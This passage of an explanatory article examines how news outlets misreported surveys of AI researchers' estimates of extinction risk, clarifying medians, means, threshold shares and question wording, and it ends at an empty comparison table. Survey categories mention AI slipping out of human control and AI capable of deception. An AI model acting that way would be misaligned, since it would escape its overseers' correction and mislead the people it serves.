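# Media retellings of AI researchers' extinction percentages

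## The surveys and the questions they asked

Since 2016, a research group called AI Impacts has asked people who publish AI research how likely advanced AI is to lead to human extinction or something about as bad. The public mostly sees their answers as a single percentage. In January 2024, for instance, Gizmodo reported that researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI causing human extinction. Some people disputed the figure, as in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

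The 5 percent figure is the median answer from the 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), in which answers varied very widely. Its questions also covered outcomes other than extinction. One gave extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome, and the others paired it with a permanent and severe loss of power by the human species.

### Whom AI Impacts invited

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, has run ESPAI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, is the fullest account of the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published it in October 2025, but the headlines of January 2024 drew on an earlier version.

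For the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the team invited only researchers who had published peer-reviewed work at a leading AI venue in the prior year. The 2022 venues were two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 the team added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR. The 2022 round ran from June 12 to August 3 and drew 738 respondents. The 2023 round drew 2,778 and ran from October 5 to 24, although Gizmodo placed it in December. Between the two rounds, ChatGPT launched and two widely signed open letters about AI safety were published. The 2016 round had 352 respondents.

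AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that almost all of its questions are identical to those of 2022 and 2016, so the rounds can be compared. Adding four venues to the original two could have made the rounds less comparable, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the new and original venues held similar opinions.

For the 2023 survey, the team wrote individually to around 20,000 researchers, every author in the six venues whose contact details it could find. AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on the method lists the inducements: advance notice, many reminders, and money (Grace mentions sending $50 to some 2,000 people). The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 15 percent of those contacted took part, and it is disputed whether the other 85 percent think differently. The team had tested the questions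 beforehand on respondents who explained aloud how they understood each one.

No respondent saw the whole questionnaire. To fit in many questions and keep the survey to about 15 minutes, the team showed most of them to a random 5 to 50 percent of respondents. The number of answers to a single question therefore looks small compared with the total number of respondents, and some readers have wrongly concluded that most people skipped the subject of extinction. AI Impacts reports that 97 percent of the 2023 respondents answered the question that gives extinction as an example, and 95 percent answered a question that names it directly. Half of the respondents rated more everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction came up.

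### The four questions

The question that nearly everyone answered was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which ESPAI defines as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore aspects of tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a jury member.

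In the impact question, respondents assume that HLMI will exist one day and say how positive or negative they expect "the overall impact of this to be on humanity, in the long run". They divide 100 percent among five kinds of impact. The best is "extremely good", with fast-growing human flourishing as the example, and the worst is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The three in between are a mostly good impact, a roughly neutral one and a mostly bad one.

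A retelling can easily omit the question's opening assumption that HLMI arrives. A respondent who puts 5 percent on the worst option is giving the chance of an extremely bad result *if* HLMI arrives. Suppose this respondent thinks HLMI has an 80 percent chance of ever arriving, and that no lesser AI could do as much harm. Their overall estimate for the bad result is then 0.8 times 5 percent, or 4 percent. The two numbers are the same for a respondent who is certain that HLMI will eventually arrive.

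Near the end of the survey each respondent got one further question, which the team drew at random from three. All three concern the same outcome: "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ in the cause or in the deadline:

- The general question reads "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing" that outcome.
- The loss-of-control question keeps the form but narrows the cause to "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
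- The hundred-year question repeats the general one and adds a time limit of one hundred years.

HLMI does not appear in any of these questions, so a respondent who doubts that it will ever exist can give a lower number. Respondents also give a single figure rather than dividing 100 percent among several outcomes.

The random draw did not split respondents evenly among the questions. In 2023, about half of the respondents (1,321) answered the general question, and about a quarter each answered the loss-of-control question (661) and the hundred-year question (655). The 2022 survey had no hundred-year question, and its extinction figures come from two much smaller groups. Of its 738 respondents, 149 answered the general question and 162 answered the one on loss of control.

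### What the respondents answered

The figures below come from Grace and colleagues. For the impact question, the figures are the chance respondents gave to the "extremely bad" option. A dash means that the paper's main text doesn't print the number. For example, it shows the means for the extinction questions only as bars in a chart.

| Question | Year | People answering | Median | Mean | Share of respondents giving 10 percent or more |
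|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact of HLMI | 2016 | up to 352 | 5% | – | – |
| Impact of HLMI | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| Impact of HLMI | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, general | 2022 | 149 | 5% | – | – |
| Extinction or disempowerment, general | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | – | 47% |
| Same, through loss of control | 2022 | 162 | 10% | – | – |
| Same, through loss of control | 2023 | 661 | 10% | – | 51% |
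| Same, within a hundred years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | – | 41% |

The last three columns give the median, the mean and the threshold share. Suppose five people answer 1, 2, 5, 10 and 60 percent. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, here 5 percent. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, here 15.6 percent. The threshold share is the fraction of people whose answer is at or above a chosen level. For a level of 10 percent, that is two people out of five, or 40 percent.

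If the most worried of the five answered 90 percent instead of 60, the mean would rise to 21.6 percent, but the median and the threshold share would not change. If instead the person who answered 10 percent answered 9, the threshold share would halve to 20 percent, the mean would barely change, and the median would stay the same.

Something like this happened between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. On the impact question the mean fell from 14 to 9 percent and the share giving 10 percent or more fell from 48 to 38 percent. The median was 5 percent both times, as it had been in 2016. A journalist working from the medians would have had no change to report, and one working from either of the other columns would have had a clear drop in concern. (The average weight on the best outcome fell a little too, so respondents in 2023 were less given to extremes in both directions.)

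The median and the mean of the answers are chances, but a threshold share is a proportion of respondents, which many readers mistake for a chance. In the 2023 result, for example, 47 percent of respondents to the general question, about 620 of 1,321, gave at least a 10 percent chance, and only the 10 percent is a probability. The share also doesn't show how far above or below 10 percent the answers were, since the 620 can include people who wrote 10 or a much higher number, and the other 700 can include people who wrote 0 or 5.

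The 10 percent threshold is a choice, and it affects how the results sound. On the impact question in 2023, 38 percent of respondents gave the worst outcome at least 10 percent, and 58 percent gave it at least 5 percent. A writer can therefore accurately report either that a majority saw at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome or that a majority put the chance below 10 percent. AI Impacts' short summary of the 2023 results includes both the median, which was 5 percent or more, and the share of participants who gave 10 percent or more, which was a third to a half.

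If more than half of a group answer 10 percent or more, the median must be at least 10 percent, and if fewer than half do, it must be lower. In 2023, 51 percent of those asked the loss-of-control question gave such an answer, compared with 47 percent of those asked the general question, which is why the medians were 10 and 5 percent. Random assignment alone would produce a four-point gap about one time in ten in groups of this size, yet the medians make one group look twice as worried as the other.

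The loss-of-control figure should be no higher than the general one, since losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment. Different people answered the two questions, so no one contradicted themselves, but the result is a reason not to put much weight on the difference between 5% and 10%.

The link between median and share also resolves a small inconsistency in the paper. In one passage Grace and colleagues describe the 41 to 51 percent as respondents who gave a chance "greater than" 10 percent, but in the abstract and the discussion they write "at least". "At least" must be correct, because if 51 percent of the loss-of-control group had answered more than 10, the median would also be above 10, and it is exactly 10. The difference matters because 10 percent is a round number that someone who is guessing might write.

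Media reports of the extinction figures seldom include several other results from the same questionnaire. In 2023, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones, and the median chance for the "extremely good" option was 10 percent, twice the median for "extremely bad". Many respondents were both optimistic and worried. Of those who leaned towards good outcomes, 48 percent still gave the worst outcome at least a 5 percent chance, and 59 percent of those who leaned towards bad outcomes gave the best at least a 5 percent chance. Grace and colleagues also asked 671 respondents about *other people's* concerns over future risks from AI, and 55 percent thought that misunderstandings of AI research account for such concerns to a large extent or almost entirely.

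Other surveys have produced different figures from ESPAI's 5 percent. Zhang and colleagues put the same five options to authors from NeurIPS and ICML in 2019, and the median for "extremely bad" among their 524 participants was 2 percent. In 2022, Karger and colleagues asked a narrower question, how likely AI is to make humanity extinct by 2100. The AI experts in that study gave a median of 3 percent, and the superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, gave 0.38 percent. Grace and colleagues report both results and describe their own as broadly in line with earlier expert surveys, while granting that those surveys differ substantially from one another. That description is generous, since results range from 0.38 to 10 percent depending on the people and the question, although those from AI specialists all fall between 2 and 10 percent.

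### The newer surveys

The answers behind the famous headlines are now at least three years old. In October 2025 Grace still described the results of the 2024 round as coming soon. AI Impacts has since published them as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. All 1,580 respondents had published at top AI venues, as in earlier rounds. AI Impacts calls the 2024 round the largest survey of AI researchers conducted at the time. That cannot be right, since its own 2023 round had nearly 1,200 more respondents. The description fits the 2023 round, and someone seems to have carried it over.

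Another survey of AI researchers reached the news on November 7, 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of respondents favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development, meaning work on the most advanced systems. This figure is again a share of respondents, but it measures support for a course of action. A person can favour a slowdown because of a 50 percent chance of catastrophe, a 1 percent chance, or a worry about jobs, so the result doesn't give a probability of extinction.

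ESPAI has a question that is fairly close to this one. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Thirty percent chose "somewhat slower" and 5 percent "much slower", against 27 percent for the current speed and 39 percent for something faster. Opinion may well have moved between the 35 percent in that survey and the more than half in the other, but some of the difference may come from the wording. The 2023 respondents had no option to stop, and their question covered all AI progress, not only work at the frontier.

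## Turning many answers into one number

A news report on thousands of answers has room for one or two numbers, and the writer who picks them has more freedom than most readers would guess. An invented survey, small enough to print in full, shows how much. Suppose 20 researchers each state the chance that AI leads to human extinction, and these are their answers in percent, sorted:

0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 10, 10, 10, 10, 20, 25, 50, 80

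Every headline in the table below accurately reports these answers. The third column shows what each figure would be if three of the people who answered 5 had answered 10.

| Statistic | Result | After three people move from 5 to 10 | Headline for the original answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 10% | Typical researcher puts extinction risk at 5 percent |
| Mean | 12.4% | 13.15% | Researchers' average estimate of extinction risk is 12 percent |
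| Share giving 5 percent or more | 65% | 65% | Most researchers see at least a 5 percent risk |
| Share giving 10 percent or more | 40% | 55% | Four in ten researchers see at least a 10 percent risk |
| Share giving more than 10 percent | 20% | 20% | Only one in five researchers put the risk above 10 percent |
| Share giving 50 percent or more | 10% | 10% | One in ten researchers think extinction at least as likely as not |

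With 20 answers, the median is halfway between the 10th and the 11th, which are both 5. The mean is 12.4, more than twice as high, mostly because two people answered 50 and 80. Those two answers make up 130 of the total of 248, and without them the mean would be 6.6. Changing "10 percent or more" to "more than 10 percent" halves the share of people counted, because four people answered exactly 10.

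When three people move from 5 to 10 percent, the 10th and 11th answers both become 10 and the median doubles. The mean rises by only 0.75 points, and the share of answers above 10 percent doesn't change. But a reporter could now write that most researchers see at least a 10 percent risk, which was false before.

The real answers from 2023, in the earlier table of results from Grace and colleagues, leave about as much room. For example, the median on the general extinction question was 5 percent, but it would have been 10 percent if about 40 of the 1,321 respondents had written 10 instead of something lower.

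Grace and colleagues describe the 10 percent threshold as both "at least" and, mistakenly, "greater than", and both wordings reached the public. BroBible reprinted the abstract, which has "at least", in *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers Sets The Chances Of AI Causing Human Extinction*. IFLScience quoted the section on extinction in *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity*. That section uses "greater than" for the extinction questions and, in the next sentence, "at least" for the impact question. Anyone who takes both literally will overestimate the gap between the two kinds of question. How much the share would drop under the stricter wording depends on how many people wrote exactly 10, which Grace and colleagues don't report, though the anonymised answers are public.

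### The headlines of January 2024

When the 2023 results came out, most headlines gave 5 percent without saying whose answer it was. New Scientist's headline, as reprinted in Case Western Reserve University's *Inamori International Center for Ethics and Excellence's Émile Torres weighs in* (2024), was "There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct, say scientists". Gizmodo's was nearly the same, *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*. Scientific American described the early January headlines as variations on this theme. Case Western's own summary, that a majority of researchers think superhuman AI could cause extinction, is vaguer and harder to fault.

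Writers could arrive at the inaccurate claim of "a 5 percent chance" by dropping a few words from either of two true results. One is that the median answer was 5 percent. The other is that 58 percent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5 percent *or more*, where 5 percent is only a threshold.

Several outlets reported the 58 percent of respondents who answered 5 percent or more as if they had all answered about 5 percent. FOX 9's *AI brings at least a 5% chance of human extinction* (2024) drops the headline's "at least" in the body of the article, where almost 58 percent of respondents "said there's a 5% chance". Business Insider wrote that almost 58 percent considered the threat "to be around 5%". Only about 20 percent of respondents gave an answer from 5 to just under 10 percent, while another 38 percent answered 10 percent or more. BroBible attributed the 5 percent chance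 to "over 1,500" researchers, which is probably the 58 percent converted into a head count (58 percent of 2,704 is 1,568), again without the "or more".

The Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* reports the correct threshold. The headline attributes the "5% or greater" figure to researchers in general, but the text attributes it to a majority of respondents.

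Other writers reported the median under the wrong name. IT Brew called it an "average estimate", which is forgivable, since people use "average" loosely. IFLScience wrongly called it the "mean prediction". The mean on the impact question was 9 percent, and the figure IFLScience reported was little more than half that.

Gizmodo made a different mistake by attaching the result of one question to the wording of another. Its first sentence gave 5 percent as the chance that AI becomes uncontrollable and wipes out humanity, but the median on ESPAI's loss-of-control question was 10 percent.

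Some of these errors understate researchers' concern. "Around 5 percent" understates the worry of everyone who answered 10 or more, and calling a median a mean hides how much the high answers would raise the actual mean. Business Insider used the figure to reassure readers that most researchers don't think such dramatic outcomes very likely. IT Brew opened its article with "Phew" and then asked whether 5 percent is good or bad, and Katja Grace answered that it is "totally bad news".

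### What a median is good for

Each respondent answered alone, and 5 percent is the median answer. "Researchers say there's a 5 percent chance" makes it sound as if they had discussed the question and agreed on a figure.

Most respondents didn't choose 5 percent. Only about 20 percent of them gave the worst outcome a chance of at least 5 but less than 10 percent, and that group includes everyone who answered exactly 5. Many answers were far from 5.

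A median also doesn't show how much people disagree. Suppose that nine of 20 researchers answer 0, two answer 5 and nine answer 90. The median is 5 percent, the same as if all 20 had answered 5, even though the researchers are sharply divided. The mean would differ, at 41 percent rather than 5, but a mean of 41 could also come from 20 people who all answer about 40, so it takes at least two numbers to describe a divided group.

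A more technical reason not to treat medians as a joint verdict is that they don't have to add up to 100 percent, even though each person's five answers to the impact question do. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, the medians were 20, 27, 16, 10 and 2 percent, from the best outcome to the worst. They add up to 75, so no one person could have given them as answers. The means always add up to 100, apart from rounding. For the 2022 round of ESPAI, AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* gives means of 24, 26, 18, 17 and 14 percent.

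Someone who wants one probability to plan with has a reason to use the mean. If you think each respondent is equally likely to have the right figure, and you have no other information, your own estimate should be the mean of their figures, which for the impact question in 2023 is 9 percent. The argument against the mean is that a few people who answer 80 or 90 percent, perhaps without much thought, can raise it a lot. Grace and colleagues note that averages of many noisy predictions have been fairly accurate in other fields, but they leave open how informative their own aggregates are.

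A median describes the typical respondent well because a handful of extreme answers have little effect on it, whether they come from people who are certain of doom or people who write 0 in protest. A median of 5 percent also rules out two common views of the field, that nearly everyone in it dismisses the risk and that most expect a catastrophe.

Reporting the median accurately takes hardly more words than reporting it inaccurately. Scientific American, for example, wrote that half of respondents predicted a probability of 5 percent or more. AI Impacts similarly writes in its FAQ that the median view puts "at least a 5% chance" on extinction or similar, but there "at least" covers the differences between ESPAI's questions. One of the four had a median of 10 percent, and a 5 percent chance within a hundred years implies at least a 5 percent chance for all time. In a comment to New Scientist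 that the Washington Examiner reprinted, Grace called the general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" much more telling than the exact figure.

### Mistaking a share of people for a chance

In the January headlines, the 5 percent was at least still a probability, but some writers have turned it into a share of researchers. The news site Decrypt wrote that only about 5 percent of researchers saw a high chance of extinction. This figure most likely comes from the median, which is the probability one person gave and doesn't show how many people hold any view.

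The median in the invented survey is also 5 percent, so the same mistake would produce the sentence "only one researcher in 20 sees a high chance of extinction". Two of the 20 answered 50 percent or more, and eight answered 10 percent or more, so one in 20 is too low whichever of these thresholds counts as "high". The mistake makes a widespread, moderate worry look like a strong conviction held by very few researchers.

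AI Impacts warns in its post on the 2022 results that a median of 5 percent does not mean that about 5 percent of people expect extremely bad outcomes. According to the post, the share of respondents who put at least a 50 percent chance on an extremely bad outcome rose from 3 percent in 2016 to 9 percent in 2022. The median was 5 percent in both years. A writer who mistook the median for that share would have given a figure slightly above it in 2016 and well below it in 2022, and would have missed that it had tripled.

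Even well-informed writers sometimes mistake a probability for a proportion of people. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, a popular blog that often covers AI risk, correctly describes an older survey in which technical AI researchers gave about a 7 percent chance of an existential catastrophe. The next sentence says that ESPAI's 2016 round had 1,634 experts, "5% of whom predicted an extremely catastrophic outcome". The 5 percent was the probability experts gave, not the share of experts who predicted that outcome. (The round also had 352 respondents, not 1,634.) The error is easy to make and hard to notice because both kinds of figure are percentages, and "5 percent of experts predicted" and "experts predicted 5 percent" are worded almost the same.

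### The dispute over the LEAP panel

In November 2025 a team of survey researchers made the opposite mistake, reporting an expected share of people as a chance. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) presented the results of its first three surveys in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The disputed question is about how far AI will have advanced by the end of 2030, not about extinction.

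Panelists read descriptions of three scenarios. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. In the moderate one, it is an effective collaborator that can do almost all such jobs that take up to five days. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best human minds. According to the paper's summary, the average expert gave a 23 percent chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario and a 28 percent chance that it would most closely resemble the slow one.

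Respondents estimated "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the general level of AI progress. The 23 percent is therefore an average of guesses about a future vote, not an estimate of the chance that the scenario will happen.

The same summary contains a second 23 percent, which is the share of experts who expected AI to score at least 90 percent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by 2030. Murphy and colleagues averaged the share who answered 90 percent or more and the share who answered more than 90, so that people who wrote exactly 90 counted half. In the invented survey, the same method would put the share at the 10 percent threshold at 30 percent, halfway between 40 and 20.

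The first public criticism came on November 14, when Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress, which could push respondents towards high expectations. Bouchard also complained that the results appeared as plain probabilities of each scenario, although respondents were asked only which of the three would match best. A co-author of the report agreed to add the words "best matching" but defended the use of probabilities. Nobody can settle objectively whether progress was "rapid", so the team relied on the panel's later judgement.

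On November 20 Bouchard added the objection that led to the correction. Someone who expects 30 percent of panelists to choose the slow scenario will answer 30, whether they are nearly certain of that result or think it only slightly more likely than not. Bouchard compared this to an election forecast, where a candidate predicted to get 55 percent of the vote could have a 70 or 90 percent chance of winning.

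A pseudonymous writer, titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, then worked out how far apart the numbers can be. Take an expert who thinks there is a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. If it happens, this expert expects 90 percent of the panel to choose "rapid". If it doesn't, they expect 20 percent to choose it anyway. The share of the panel they should expect to choose "rapid" is

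0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%.

This answer would also earn the best expected score because, as titotal reports, the institute scores the question by squared error. The calculation also works in reverse. If an expert with the same view of the panel answers 23 percent, they put the chance of rapid progress at (23 − 20) / (90 − 20), or about 4 percent. An expected vote share equals the chance the expert assigns to rapid progress if the expert believes the panel will be unanimous and correct. Otherwise, the two are equal only if the errors the expert expects from the panel happen to cancel out.

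Probably few panelists did this arithmetic. The question, with its scenarios, ran to three and a half pages and had no reminder at the end of what to estimate. At least one participant, a superforecaster, later said he had misread it. Nobody can now tell whether most of the others also just wrote down how likely they found each scenario. If they did, the original "23 percent chance" was roughly right by accident.

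The institute accepted the point about wording, and by December 2 it had revised the report to say that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, still defended asking experts to predict the panel's answers. He argued that it is useful to know what an expert thinks their peers will conclude, especially if the expert is too stubborn to change their own mind, and that researchers can reward accurate predictions of this kind. He also said the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which had other support. titotal accepted that this was one question out of 18 and that some questions need to be scoreable, but wanted the survey to also ask directly for the chance of each scenario. That seems right, because rewording the report can't recover what the panelists had in mind.

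A later LEAP question avoids the problem. In the spring of 2026, panelists gave the probability that more than half of them would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median among experts was 80 percent. This is a real probability, but it measures whether most of the panel will agree that the technology exists, not whether it will exist.

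The summary of the Forecasting Research Institute's next survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), also makes clear whose estimates it reports. One risk the survey covers is an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the people alive within five years. "The median expert" puts the chance of one by 2100 at 10 percent if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid and at 2 percent if it is slow.

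## How "extremely bad outcomes" became "extinction"

The event that headlines gave a 5 percent chance was usually simpler than the one in ESPAI's questions. Writers dropped the "e.g." before human extinction, the alternative of severe disempowerment, the assumption that HLMI will exist, the cause of the disaster, or the time limit. Some of these omissions barely matter, but others turn the figure into an answer to a question that respondents were not asked.

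### What the retellings dropped

The impact question gives human extinction only as an example of an "extremely bad" outcome. A respondent could put 5 percent on that option while thinking of a permanent worldwide dictatorship or a war that kills half of humanity. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* appears on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book that argues against building superhuman AI. It quotes the option with its "e.g." intact, but then argues as if 5 percent were the chance of killing every human being on the planet.

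Grace and colleagues loosened the wording themselves. According to their abstract, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to "outcomes as bad as human extinction". The 38 percent comes from the impact question, and an outcome can be extremely bad without being as bad as extinction. In their discussion, they go further and treat the answers to all four questions as being about extinction or disempowerment. A journalist who read only the abstract, or BroBible's reprint of it, could not have noticed that the wording had changed.

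The extinction questions include "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". New Scientist left that phrase out of its headline about a 5 percent chance of humans going extinct, and OODA Loop, a technology and security news site, carried the same headline. A respondent who sees a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone and a 4 percent chance that people survive but permanently lose any say in their future would answer 5 percent, and the headline would overstate their estimate of extinction fivefold. Katja Grace was more careful when she told New Scientist that most researchers "don't find it strongly implausible that advanced AI destroys humanity", since "destroys" can cover both outcomes.

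FOX 9's headline, "AI brings at least a 5% chance of human extinction", left out the assumption that HLMI will exist. Respondents were judging machines that outdo human workers at every task, which as a group they gave a 50 percent chance of being feasible by 2047. Many readers in early 2024 probably thought of ChatGPT instead and could have taken the number as a warning about existing chatbots. The Washington Examiner roughly kept the condition by writing that "superintelligence" *would* pose the risk.

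Gizmodo tied the 5 percent to an AI that becomes uncontrollable, but the general question also covers people who use AI to destroy one another. In 2023, 73 percent of the respondents to another ESPAI question thought that AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses deserved substantial or extreme concern. If an AI did what its users wanted and helped them make a virus that wiped out humanity, that would count under the general question but not under the one on loss of control. A reader of Gizmodo would conclude that keeping AI under control removes the whole 5 percent risk.

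Only one of ESPAI's four questions sets a time limit, and readers can easily attach a nearby date to a risk that has none. After its opening sentence on extinction, Gizmodo moved on to pop songs and bestsellers that AI might write before 2030, and joked that our AI overlords will at least entertain us before they kill us. But even the question with a deadline allowed a hundred years. If a 5 percent risk were spread evenly over a century, only about 0.3 percentage points would fall in the six years before 2030. The abstract by Grace and colleagues also omits the deadline, although its range of 38 to 51 percent includes the 41 percent from the hundred-year question.

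### Does the difference matter?

The case for treating "extremely bad" as roughly "extinction" rests on similar medians, 5 percent for extremely bad outcomes and 5 or 10 percent for extinction or disempowerment. Grace and colleagues write that this "might suggest" that most of the extremely bad outcomes respondents had in mind involved extinction or disempowerment. If so, dropping the "e.g." is not very misleading.

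The threshold shares make this inference look weaker. In 2023, 47 percent of respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10 percent chance on the general question, but only 38 percent gave extremely bad outcomes at least that chance. The second share should be at least as high as the first, because extremely bad outcomes include extinction, and also disempowerment if it is as severe as extinction. Respondents could also take HLMI for granted on the impact question, which should have raised the second share further.

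One possible explanation is the question format, because respondents divided 100 percent among five options in the impact question but wrote a single figure in the others. If the format can shift answers that much, similar medians don't show that respondents were imagining the same outcomes. Comparing each person's two answers would be a better test, since nearly every respondent answered both kinds of question.

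Even if the inference is right, it only supports reading "extremely bad" as "extinction or disempowerment", not as extinction alone. In the October 2025 FAQ from AI Impacts, Grace lists this ambiguity as one of the survey's real limitations. She writes that it isn't clear how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests the fraction is low. Some respondents mentioned other risks in their written comments, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about things other than extinction.

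Grace also explains that the team chose the broader wording because it was interested in any future that is effectively the end of humanity, including ones with survivors. She sees no need to separate extinction from those other futures for many purposes, and that is reasonable. A government deciding whether advanced AI deserves serious attention would still be concerned if it learned that people might survive with no power over their future.

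But Grace concedes that the phrase "risk of extinction" can mislead if many respondents had something else in mind, especially if "extinction" makes readers think of different causes. For example, a reader may picture an engineered plague, but safeguards against plagues wouldn't stop gradual disempowerment, which could happen as people hand more and more decisions to machines.

The shorter phrase also leads to false comparisons. Karger and colleagues asked about extinction alone, and the AI experts they surveyed gave it a 3 percent chance. A reader who compares that figure with ESPAI's "5 percent chance of extinction" will think the two surveys disagree, although a person could consistently give both answers, because ESPAI's question also covered similarly bad outcomes. Writing "extinction or something similarly bad" avoids the problem and adds only four words.

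### From "plausible" to "will"

A survey with a more cautious question was retold less accurately. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. One statement in the survey was that it is "plausible" that decisions by AI or machine-learning systems "could cause a catastrophe this century" at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

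Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree, and Michael and colleagues told them to pick a weak option even if they leaned only slightly. Of those who took a side, 36 percent agreed at least weakly. The results cover 327 people who had recently published at least two papers at the field's main venues, about 5 percent of the 6,323 who qualified. At most about 118 people therefore agreed at least weakly.

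The 36 percent figure can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe. "Plausible" and "could" are hedges, so someone who puts the chance of such a catastrophe at 1 percent may agree with the statement, while someone who puts it at 5 percent may not. The statement also describes extreme damage, and some respondents commented that they would have agreed with a milder comparison than all-out nuclear war. Michael and colleagues infer that 36 percent undercounts the people seriously worried about harm from AI. Other respondents objected to the idea that AI systems make decisions at all, because people choose the training data and decide where to use the system.

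Michael and colleagues were the first to drop the word "plausible", in the paper itself. They gave each statement a short label, labeling this one "AI decisions could cause nuclear-level catastrophe", which also omits "this century". Respondents saw only the full statement.

The label then spread through the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*, a yearly review of the field from Stanford University's HAI institute. It reports that "only 36%" of researchers feel that AI decisions could cause nuclear-level catastrophe. The review identifies the respondents as NLP researchers, but it also calls the survey one of the most complete pictures of the attitudes of "AI researchers". The chapter's list of highlights includes NLP researchers' views on regulation and the influence of private firms but omits the 36 percent figure, which news outlets reported anyway.

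*A.I. could lead to a ‘nuclear-level catastrophe’* (Bove, April 2023) attributed this view to "a third of researchers" in its headline. The article mentions NLP, but it also refers to experts in AI and computer science, and at one point to "the Stanford researchers surveyed", although Stanford had only reprinted the results. Bove wrongly presented the 36 percent as the people who don't regard AI's effect on society as positive. According to Stanford HAI, 87 percent of respondents expected the future impact of NLP research to be good, so many of the 36 percent almost certainly did too.

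Three weeks later Fortune (2023), which had published Bove's article, described the respondents as "A.I. and computer science researchers" in a Stanford survey. It also added a condition that was not in the statement, that people entrust "advanced versions of A.I. with important decisions".

The Jerusalem Post, which also credited the survey to Stanford, misread "nuclear-level" as describing the type of disaster rather than the scale of the damage. The newspaper asked in a subheading how AI could lead to a nuclear catastrophe, then remarked that the survey "didn't exactly explain" this.

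IT-Online ran the most distorted version, taken from Atlas VPN, a company that sells internet privacy software. According to this version, more than a third of "credible AI experts" believe that AI will, rather than could, cause a nuclear-level catastrophe before the century ends. It restored the deadline that others had dropped, but it turned a possibility into a prediction. Believing that something will happen means thinking it more likely than not, and respondents didn't have to think that to agree.

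Other outlets identified the field more accurately. Fox News named NLP and credited the survey to researchers from three universities. IEEE Spectrum also named NLP, and objected to Stanford's "only" with the subheading "Only a third of researchers think AI could cause catastrophe. Only?"

Calling NLP researchers "AI experts" is defensible, since they study language models, but the broader name hides how particular the group was. Fifty-eight percent of respondents worked in the United States, compared with 35 percent of the members of the field's main association, and 37 percent of respondents had heard of the survey through Twitter. Dropping the word "plausible" did more damage, because without it readers can't tell how little a respondent had to believe to agree.

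### A $100 billion catastrophe under "kill us all"

In 2026 an article about human extinction included a much milder kind of disaster. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland in which 272 experts judged 24 risks from AI. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing those of others. For each risk within their expertise, they divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period up to late 2030.

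An outcome counted as "catastrophic" if it caused more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilization-scale damage to things like democracy and privacy. The costliest hurricanes have passed the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equally severe. They give the example of permanent authoritarian rule, which might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

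On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm if organizations and governments took no further AI-specific precautions. The highest figure was 21.5 percent, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design. That estimate fell to 12 percent assuming practical, cost-effective precautions.

These figures are much higher than ESPAI's, but they describe a different event, as a comparison of the surveys' wordings shows:

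| Survey | Outcome | Cause | Time limit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
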